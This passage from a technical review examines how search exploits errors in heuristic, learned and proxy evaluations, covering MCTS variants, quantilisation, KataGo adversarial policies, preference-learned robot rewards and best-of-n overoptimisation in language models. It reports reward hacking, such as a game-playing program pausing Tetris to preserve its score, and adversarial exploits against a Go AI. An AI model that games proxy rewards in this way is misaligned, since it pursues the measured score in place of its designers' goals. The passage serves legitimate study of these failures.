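| Lines of Action, without progressive bias | 0.2 | 59.9% |
| Lines of Action, with progressive bias | 0.2 | 50.6% |

In Kalah, the method helped with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. In Chinese Checkers and the card game Hearts, it made no significant difference. The tiny advantage with progressive bias in Lines of Action is probably real, because it was measured over 32,000 games, but its size suggests that the two methods supply much the same information.

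The minimax part of the method matters. In Breakthrough, the full method won 67.8% of its games against a version that mixed in each move's own heuristic score without looking further ahead, and 64% to 82% against programs that switched from averages to maximums after a set number of visits.

Lanctot and colleagues had hoped the method would help MCTS with traps. But it didn't solve a set of Lines of Action endgame positions any faster, and they couldn't construct a Breakthrough position where it dealt with a trap that ordinary MCTS missed. They concluded that the reason for its success is more subtle. The win rates therefore don't show that it reduced over-valuation.

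They also suggest that a large gap between the two numbers could indicate where the tree needs more search. When the problem is over-valuation, this would be a better use of the second number than averaging the two. In the example, the gap is 0.9 for B and only 0.2 for A, so the search would examine B more closely. However, a gap doesn't show which number is wrong, and two numbers with the same error leave no gap.

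### Small minimax searches inside the tree

Another way to improve a heuristic score is to look a few moves ahead before using it. Baier and Winands (2018), in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, did this at three points in MCTS: when choosing moves in a playout, when scoring a state instead of finishing the playout, and when setting a new node's starting value. They tested each change in Othello, 6×6 Breakthrough, and Catch the Lion, a small relative of Japanese chess. The table shows how often the version with a small minimax search beat the version that used the evaluation directly, with one second per move.

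| Where the small search goes | Othello | Breakthrough | Catch the Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing playout moves | 37.1% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Scoring a state | 26.9% | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| Setting starting values | 76.2% | 36.4% | 97.6% |
| Setting starting values, with a narrower search | 92.4% | 80.3% | 98.9% |

Most of the losses come from the time these searches take. When Baier and Winands gave both versions the same number of simulations instead of the same time, the versions with minimax won in all three games at each of the three points, given a suitable search depth. Starting values work best within a time limit because each node needs only one small search, which can wait until the node has had a few visits. In Catch the Lion, the small searches cut the program from 58,000 simulations per second to 870, and it still won nearly every game. The narrower search tries promising moves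 first and ignores all but the best few, which made searches of five to eight plies practical.

A small search can correct errors that a few moves would expose, such as counting a piece that the opponent is about to capture. Neither a small search nor quiescence search can correct the score of a fortress.

The program can also depend more on the evaluation. In Othello, the best setting without the narrower search gave the starting value the weight of 5,000 visits, whereas in Go programs playouts outweigh it after a few dozen. If the small search overrated a state by 0.3, and later results were accurate, the error would still be 0.25 after 1,000 real visits. Baier and Winands found that, in general, playouts never override the starting values at the vast majority of nodes in the strongest programs.

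In Baier and Winands's Breakthrough experiments, a version of MCTS that scored new states directly with the evaluation won only 41.9% of games against ordinary MCTS with random playouts, although it ran about twice as many simulations per second. They suspect that the evaluation wasn't accurate enough to replace playouts.

In Catch the Lion, a program that scored states with a one-move search won only 14.8% of its games against one that used the evaluation directly, even though both ran the same number of simulations. One likely reason is the error Shannon described, which is to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange. The evaluation in this game counts only material, so a one-move search will often favour a line that ends with a capture. Programs that searched two or three moves ahead also lost to the direct evaluation, winning 38.2% and 35.9% of their games, while one that searched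 four moves ahead won 86.8% in a test with fewer simulations. A slightly deeper search inside MCTS can therefore make the whole program weaker. Baier and Winands measured only wins, so the cause could also be something other than inflated scores.

### An extra move that follows the heuristic

A heuristic can also be a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every state. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (Nguyen, Lee and Leong, 2012) adds the policy to the tree as an extra move at every node. When the paper's program, UCT-Aux, selects this move, it follows the policy to the end of the simulation and adds nothing to the tree below. UCT-Aux uses UCT's usual formula to choose between the extra move and the ordinary ones, so it selects the extra move more often where the policy does well than where the policy does badly.

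This guards against over-valuation in a way that a heuristic score can't. If there is no opponent and the simulator is accurate, the extra move's average measures what the policy achieves from that state. No policy can do better on average than the best available plan, so the extra move's average can exceed the state's true value only by luck.

In the main test of UCT-Aux, a boat crosses a 30×30 grid in shifting winds, and each square has a 40% chance of being blocked. The heuristic policy steers towards the goal. It is nearly optimal in open water but can leave the boat going back and forth behind an obstacle. UCT-Aux beat ordinary UCT with the same number of simulations. Using the same heuristic for starting values or in playouts made UCT worse, because the search then relied on it behind obstacles too. UCT-Aux also did best in a game about herding a sheep away from ghosts, especially with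 few simulations.

The method failed with a more moderate policy, which takes the best action 20% of the time and otherwise moves at random. This policy is nearly always better than random play but far from optimal. UCT estimated the value of ordinary moves with random playouts, so the extra move looked better almost everywhere and received most of the visits. After 200,000 simulations, the tree had about 6,000 nodes, compared with 107,000 for ordinary UCT.

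In this case, the extra move's value was accurate, but the search went wrong because random playouts underrated the other moves. A method that prevents over-valuation can therefore still lead to bad choices. Given enough simulations, UCT-Aux corrects this error, since its probability of choosing a wrong action goes to zero as UCT's does, but that may take far more simulations than anyone can run. Nguyen and colleagues recommend heuristics that are excellent in some states and terrible in others over ones that are mediocre everywhere. They hadn't yet adapted the method to games with an opponent, where the policy's results would also depend on how well the simulated opponent plays.

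### Choosing at random from the top fraction

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, changes how the planner chooses an option, whereas the methods so far change the scores and still choose the highest. It needs a *base distribution*, a reasonably safe way of picking options at random, such as imitating what people usually do. The planner ranks the options by score, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability.

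The method limits how often the planner can land in a blind spot, even if nobody knows where the blind spot is. Let $B(S)$ be the probability that the base distribution picks an option from some set $S$, and let $T$ be the top fraction, so that $B(T) = q$. The probability that the planner picks from $S$ is then

$$P(S) = \frac{B(S \cap T)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{B(S)}{q}$$

If the blind spot has a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and $q = 0.1$, the planner chooses a state from it at most $0.001/0.1 = 1\%$ of the time. This limit holds however much the heuristic overrates these states, because at worst they all make it into the top tenth.

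A smaller $q$ makes the planner choose higher-scoring options but weakens this limit. Suppose the true values of ordinary states are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluation scores these states exactly. States in the blind spot have a true value of −10, but the evaluation scores them above all ordinary states.

| $q$ | Chance of choosing a blind-spot state | Average true value of the choice |
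|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −10 |

Without the blind spot, $q = 0.001$ would give an average of 3.4, so with $q = 0.1$ the planner loses about half of the gain possible with a perfect evaluation. Choosing the best $q$ requires a rough idea of how common the blind spot is and how much damage it does. A planner that draws ten states at random and takes the best also has a limit of 1%, which is why the blind spot hardly mattered with ten candidates in the earlier calculation.

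The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If that distribution picks bad options 5% of the time, the guarantee at $q = 0.1$ only limits the chance of a bad choice to 50%. In chess, picking uniformly among 30 legal moves is a poor base, since at $q = 0.1$ the program would choose at random among its three highest-scoring moves. If only one move avoided a loss, the program would usually pick a losing one.

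Quantilising each step of a plan separately can also remove the protection. Suppose random actions reach an overrated state after six steps in one run out of a million. If the planner applies $q = 0.1$ at every step, it can make each of the six actions up to ten times as likely. That can multiply the chance of reaching the state by up to $10^6$, so the planner could reach it every time. If it quantilises complete six-step plans instead, the chance is at most 10 in a million. Planners can construct overrated states move by move, as in Berliner's example of the knight on e5, so this difference matters. But ranking whole plans requires generating enough of them to find where the top tenth begins, and the planner can't commit to a whole plan when an opponent chooses half the moves.

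Quantilisation doesn't correct any values. The options in the top tenth still have inflated scores on average, so predicting how well the planner's choice will turn out requires a separate correction.

### Using the lowest of several evaluations

A planner with several evaluations can score each state by the lowest of them, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement, and then choose the state with the highest result. Nguyen and colleagues, in their work on HAVER, describe a similar method for noisy samples, the *maxmin estimator* of Lan and colleagues (2020). It divides the samples into groups, finds each option's lowest estimate across the groups, and takes the highest of these.

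If three evaluations have independent, normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest score is on average $0.85\sigma$ below the true value. The reduction is larger where the evaluations are less reliable, which can improve the choice. In the shrinkage example, a quiet position scored 2.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a tangled one scored 2.5 with $\sigma = 2$. If those scores are averages over many such evaluations, the lowest of three would average about 1.6 for the quiet position and 0.8 for the tangled one. The planner would then choose the quiet position, as it did with shrinkage, but would not need a prior.

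Lower-bound scoring can also protect against systematic errors, as long as the evaluations overrate different states. Suppose each of three evaluations overrates one state in 1,000. The table gives the chance that a search encounters at least one state that all three overrate.

| Evaluations | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| Three, with unrelated blind spots | Practically 0 | 0.001% |
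| Three, sharing a tenth of their blind spots | 1% | 63% |
| Three, with the same blind spot | 10% | Over 99.9% |

Even a small overlap in the three evaluations' errors removes most of the protection in a large search, because one state that all three overvalue is enough to mislead the search. All three give that state a similarly high score, so a penalty for disagreement barely lowers it.

The chess programs that captured the queen in Dvoretsky's fortress position were written by different people, but they all counted extra material as progress towards a win. Taking the lowest of their scores would probably have lowered the capture's value slightly but left it ranked first. Adding one evaluation based on something else, such as whether the attacking pieces can get through at all, would have helped more than adding several that counted material.

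Using a lower bound from several evaluations requires at least one extra evaluation for every state, so the planner has time to search fewer states. It also penalises good moves that only one of the evaluations scores highly. In the position where White wins by sacrificing a pawn with 1.g3-g4, a planner that used the lowest score would reject the winning move if even one of its evaluations counted only the lost pawn.

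## Do planners exploit learned evaluations and proxy rewards in the same way?

An evaluation can also be learned from data, such as records of human play, a program's games against itself, or people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Outside board games, the evaluation is usually a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that the planner maximises in place of what its designers want. A planner might exploit errors in such a score just as a chess program exploits a half-finished exchange, but the designers are less likely to know where the errors are.

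### A program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an early program whose evaluation falls between hand-designed and learned. The program plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console with 2,048 bytes of working memory, and reads this memory instead of the screen. It searches a short recording of a person playing for bytes whose values go up, on the assumption that winning always makes some number rise, such as the score or the player's position in the level.

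A single byte is often not enough to track progress. For example, when a player moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number drops from 4 to 1. The program therefore compares lists of bytes in dictionary order, so a later byte counts only if all the earlier ones are equal. With the world first and the level second, 2-1 ranks above 1-4. The program builds many such orderings from different parts of the recording and weights each one by how far it ranks the end of the recording above the beginning.

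To choose its next inputs, the program keeps 40 possible futures, which are sequences of button presses lasting up to 13 seconds. In an emulator, it tries each candidate for the next sixth of a second followed by each future, and picks the candidate that raises the orderings most. The emulator reproduces the console exactly, so the program always predicts the effects of its inputs correctly and can be misled only by the score.

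The program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress, so it stacked pieces quickly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The score counted more than points, since some of the orderings for Tetris seem to contain frame counters, which rise steadily whatever the player does. Murphy had noticed in other games that waiting usually improved part of the score, because the frame counters and the console's position in the music kept advancing. He thought paused states looked like modest progress for the same reason. The program credits a candidate only with futures in which the orderings rise. A paused future adds a small amount, presumably more than one in which the game ends, so pausing scores higher. The program could press pause because the person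 in the recording had pressed it to get through the menus.

This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, since Murphy didn't break down the Tetris score at the moment of the pause. The pause may not have been a bad choice, because by then every alternative apparently led to a loss. The damaging choices came earlier, when the program stacked pieces for points. In Bubble Bobble, pausing was useful. On its last life the program paused for about a thousand frames, until one of its random futures looked good, and then killed three monsters.

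Super Mario Bros. gives better evidence that the problem was the score rather than the search. In the second level, the program would jump onto a ledge to collect coins and stay there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on this part, and the longer-term search he added for it didn't help. He then found that the weights mistakenly gave credit to orderings that started high and fell during play. After he corrected the mistake, the program took the coins, jumped back down and finished the level on its first attempt. This evidence comes from only a few runs of one game.

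### Positions that KataGo misjudges

KataGo's tree search relies on estimates of the chance of winning, which come from a network trained on games KataGo played against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo. The adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

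The adversary's main method is to place a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it with a ring, then surround the ring from outside and capture it. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A human beginner can learn to see the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's web page, notes that this estimate stays high many moves after KataGo can no longer save the ring.

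| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human player at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, since each figure comes from only 50 games, but the overall decline is clear.

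The adversary's lower win rate could also mean that it predicts KataGo less well when KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether more search improved KataGo's choices in individual positions. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, a Go expert picked the last position in which KataGo could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

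It did not solve the problem, though, partly because the adversary adapted. Those ten games came from an earlier version trained against at most 256 visits, while a later version trained against up to 131,072. When the later version beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games from the earlier version. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

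An earlier adversary relied on a mistake that a small amount of search corrects. It got KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass while apparently far ahead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. After its last move, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, about 15% against KataGo with eight visits, and almost none against 32 visits or more. The end of the game was only two moves away, so even a tiny search could reach an exact result.

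In the ring positions, KataGo's values are much too high, and it chooses losing moves when winning ones are available. But extra search improved its choices on the whole. The opposing program searched for these errors, and the experiments don't show that KataGo's own search leads it toward rings.

### Defences for KataGo

Wang and colleagues stopped the passing trick with a hand-written rule that prevents KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost every game. The researchers found the rings when they repeated the attack against the modified program.

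Nobody has written a similar rule for rings. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has instead started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against an updated network that used 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from KataGo's training and two other defences. For one of these, they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer* instead of the *convolutional* network KataGo usually uses. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network judges groups by a local method that fails on large rings,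 and a transformer might not share that weakness. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
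| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped most. The resulting program beat all the earlier adversaries, and one of the new attacks almost stopped working once the program searched more. But the last round's adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the program, still won 42% of its games at a high search budget.

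The transformer's defeat counts against the local-method explanation. The original adversary had never played the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to judge rings properly, but they didn't test this directly.

Every defence worked against the attacks it was trained on but failed against new ones that look like minor variations to a human. In Zahavy and colleagues' tests, training on fortresses carried over better to new fortresses, but nobody then searched for ones that AlphaZero still misjudged. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that ways to generate varied attacks with less computing might eventually make a full defence possible.

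### A robot planner with rewards learned from preferences

In robotics, designers often can't write down what they want a robot to do. One solution is to show people pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour, ask which is better, and train a network to give higher rewards to the behaviour they prefer. A planner then searches for actions with a high learned reward.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what this search does to the *true return*, the total reward under the task's real scoring rule. Their planner was MPPI, the sampling-based method that Tian and colleagues also tested on world models. It starts from a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates recorded behaviour, and repeats three steps:

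1. It makes 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 time steps.
2. It simulates each variation and adds up the learned rewards to get a score $\hat J_i$.
3. It averages the variations with weights proportional to $e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$ and carries out the first action of the result.

The *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner favours high scores. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda = 3$ gentle search and $\lambda = 0.01$ hard search. If one plan scores 0.1 more than another, it gets about 3% more weight in gentle search and about 22,000 times as much weight in hard search. Both use the same number of plans, but hard search comes close to picking the highest-scoring one.

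The planner used the task's exact simulator, so it made no prediction errors of the kind Tian and colleagues' adversarial rate detects. As a control, Bakshi and Bose ran the same planner with the true reward, which they call a perfect scorer. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, which are simulated running robots, they used 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate. "Synthetic" labels come from a program that compares clips by their true return, with some noise.

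| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

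In every column, hard search with the learned reward did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy alone. With the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy in every column except Hopper. The learned reward must therefore cause most of the loss in the other columns.

The Hopper results don't support the same conclusion. Going from gentle to hard search lowered the planner's score by 112 points with the learned reward and by 179 with the true one. Hard search often made the robot fall before the end of the episode, and a planner that looks 20 steps ahead can't foresee this. With only 10 to 20 runs per figure, the remaining gap of 40 points between the two rewards could easily be chance.

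Window-open, another task for the arm, is an exception in the other direction. Search with the learned reward raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, however many labels the reward had learned from. Adding noise to the cloned plan lowered the return only a little in this task, and selecting by learned reward raised it by more. In most of the other tasks, the noise lowered the return by more than selection could raise it. Even without search, the planner in window-open spent most of its time in states unlike the labelled data, so unfamiliar states alone aren't enough to make search harmful.

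More labels helped in one task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search opened the drawer reliably and scored 948, higher than the cloned policy's score, but it scored only 319 on plate-slide.

A separate test varied the number of candidates instead of the temperature. A program made $N$ noisy copies of the cloned policy's action and chose the one that a scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels rated highest. With 16 or more candidates, the return was much lower than with a single noisy action, both on the drawer (530 against 755) and on plate-slide (375 against 878). When the scorer was trained on 2,000 labels, selecting helped at every $N$.

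### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The usual check on a learned reward is *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons kept out of training that it gets right. The reward trained on 300 human labels scored highest, at 97%. One of the two researchers had labelled the pairs blind, and where they chose a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Planning with this reward opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the search was gentle, but in none of the 20 at each temperature of 0.1 or below, where the search was harder.

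The labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. To test whether this mattered, Bakshi and Bose trained new rewards on the same pairs. When they ranked every pair by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs that the labeller had decided, again ranked by true return, hard search never opened the drawer.

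The undecided pairs were therefore the informative ones. A planner compares 256 variations of one plan, which differ from each other far less than most labelled clips do. A reward can score good clips above bad ones and still rank these variations poorly. In a recorded episode with the human-label reward, the arm pulled back about 10 cm short of the handle. A person comparing clips would rarely need to reward that last 10 cm, because it's easy to see whether the drawer opens.

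Human labels sometimes work better, however. On plate-slide, hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs.

Bakshi and Bose also measured the correlation between learned and true returns among the planner's own proposals. For the drawer reward trained on 500 synthetic labels, this correlation was only 0.07, despite a held-out accuracy of 88%. For Hopper it was 0.66, although the step-by-step correlation between learned and true rewards on the labelled data was only 0.08.

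They prove a bound that shows why the proposals matter. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the $N$ proposals, and $w_i$ the weight of plan $i$ relative to equal weighting, so that the weights average 1. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain that the learned reward predicts from selection, and $\Delta$ the true gain. Then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

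An error common to all the plans cancels out, as it did when the evaluation added 3 to every option. If the planner weights all plans equally, $s = 0$. If it puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans, $s$ is about 16, so the predicted gain can be too high by $16\sigma_e$. This happens when the error is concentrated on the plan that the planner picks. With independent normal errors, the optimizer's curse would give an average excess of only about $2.8\sigma_e$. The larger figure grows with $\sqrt{N}$, much faster than the excess from random errors.

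The bound also gives a rule for how hard to search. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no selection is guaranteed to help, and the planner should weight all plans equally. Otherwise, the best temperature depends on $\sigma_e$, which Bakshi and Bose estimated by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return. With this rule, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-slide tasks and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. The rule was therefore safe, but running the cloned policy without planning would have worked better on these tasks.

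A deployed robot would need a person to do the ranking. When the person who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the reward, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, the drawer opened in all 10.

### Overrated states and plans that don't hold up

Harder search could lower the true return in two ways. The planner might reach states that the reward overrates (extremal Goodhart), or it might keep choosing plans that look good only at planning time (regressional Goodhart). To tell these apart, Bakshi and Bose used the learned reward to score the episode that the robot carried out. As search gets harder, this score should rise if the planner is reaching overrated states and fall if its plans only look good in advance.

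They then tested this interpretation by trying a remedy. They trained five scorers on the same labels and subtracted a penalty for disagreement among them, which should help if only some of the scorers overrate the states that the planner visits. In the table, "True gain from selection" is how much better the favoured plans really were than the average proposal, summed over an episode.

| Task | Learned score of the executed episode | True gain from selection | True return without and with the penalty |
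|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Rose sharply | −151 | 504, 801 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | Fell | −373 | 216, 261 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | Fell | Positive | 436, 406 |

The top row fits their account well. The arm moved into a part of the workspace that the reward rated highly and the labelled data never covered. The penalty largely prevented this.

The other two rows fit less well. Bakshi and Bose compare them to the optimizer's curse, but independent random errors of equal size can't make the chosen plans worse than the average proposal. With human labels, the chosen plans were much worse and the drawer stayed shut in every run, which suggests a systematic error that all five scorers had learned from the same labels. On plate-slide, the chosen plans really were better over the planner's 20-step horizon, and the loss came afterwards. The same planner did well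 with the true reward, so the learned reward must still be at fault, perhaps because it led the arm into positions that were bad for later steps. Bakshi and Bose describe the two patterns as an unproven interpretation.

The most effective remedy was to label clips from the planner's own episodes. When half of the 500 labels went to these clips, hard search's score on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, higher than the cloned policy's score.

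The basic result doesn't depend on having an exact simulator. With a learned model of the drawer task, harder search still lowered the return, from 842 to 650, while planning with the true reward returned 1,013. However, all the tasks were simulated, the scorers were small networks, and the human labels for the arm came from the two researchers themselves.

### What changes when the evaluation is learned

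A designer can often find the errors in a hand-written formula by reading it, as Shannon did with half-finished exchanges, but reading a network's weights doesn't reveal that it misjudges rings. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. People can guess that a network will be unreliable where its training data are thin. *Ishinoshita*, for example, is a rare Go pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures the opponent's stones in return. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports a network whose values for some of these positions were the reverse of the truth, perhaps because it had seen too few. But too many things are rare in the data for anyone to list them all.

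A rare error also matters more when an opponent knows of it, because the opponent can bring it about in almost every game. This happened with hand-designed evaluations too. Friedel drew against a chess computer by exploiting its horizon effect, but he had to understand the fault first. KataGo's adversary found the rings by trial and error, and people then learned the trick from its games. A Go expert on Wang's team won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo-based program on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine free moves at the start.

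Ordinary playing strength is a poor guide to this risk. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for a card game that search with learned networks. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them, though there was only one training run for each.

Search can correct a learned evaluation in Go when it reaches finished games, just as it can correct a hand-designed one in chess. Bakshi and Bose's planner has no such check because the learned reward scores every step of every plan, so looking further ahead would only add more learned scores.

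## Does it happen when language models search with a verifier?

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes, so it tends to give a different solution each time it attempts a problem. A program can search by generating many solutions and using a second network to choose among them. The second network is usually a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a response, or a *verifier*, which predicts whether a solution is correct.

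The simplest method is *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Beam search* scores unfinished solutions after every step, keeps the best few and continues those. MCTS works much as it does in games. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a state is the text so far and an action adds the next piece of reasoning. In each method the verifier takes the place of the heuristic evaluation. However, even a finished response may have only an estimated score, unlike a finished chess game, which has a result.

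### A true reward that rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen heavy optimisation against a reward model backfire, but measuring the effect takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the response it picked.

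To express how strongly the search selects, they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n it depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R = 0$ is the average score without selection, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero when $d$ is twice as large. The proxy score keeps rising throughout.

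Since KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the decline can take many samples. By this formula, a gold score that peaks at 10 samples loses its whole gain at about 740, and one that peaks at 100 loses it at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it with up to 60,000 samples.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

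The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would follow the shrinkage formula, so a higher proxy score would always predict a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that another form of Goodhart's law is involved. Their gold standard was also a network, so the curves show how the proxies diverge from that network, not from what people want.

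### How many samples are too many?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a bound on what best-of-n can lose. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary responses, and let $C$ measure how rare good responses are among them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with reliably giving good responses is at most of the order of

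$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. More samples shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them, but increase the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 at 100 samples. At 10,000 it is 1, the entire scale.

The $\sqrt{n}$ arises because best-of-n can make a response up to $n$ times as likely as it was before. For quantilisation, the limit is $1/q$ times. A blind spot that hardly affects $\varepsilon$ can therefore mislead a large search. Huang and colleagues construct worst-case problems in which the loss grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$.

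They also propose a method that doesn't favor high scores more strongly as the number of samples grows. It picks a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and sets the cutoff so that these excesses average a fixed number $\beta$, counting responses below the cutoff as zero. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta = 0.1$. The cutoff is then 0.6, the excesses are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the method picks the top response 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. In the worst case, best-of-n has a loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the ideal $n$, while this method reduces the loss to order $\varepsilon$. The best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a designer may not know.

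The experiments used school maths problems (GSM8K), maths and chemistry questions (MMLU) and harder maths problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the ordinary responses of one language model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples. The columns show results for four reward models with different numbers of parameters.

| Task and method | 1.4 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
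|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, cutoff method | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, cutoff method | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, cutoff method | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-n's accuracy on GSM8K rose at first as the number of samples grew, then fell below the accuracy without search. With the larger reward models, thousands of samples still brought large gains, although the table can't show whether fewer samples would have done better. Many of the differences between best-of-n and the cutoff method are within the margin of error, and the cutoff method had the advantage of using the best $\beta$ for each case.

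The shape of the curve is the subject of Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They rank responses by proxy reward, so that each has a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at that percentile, best-of-n earns an average of

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

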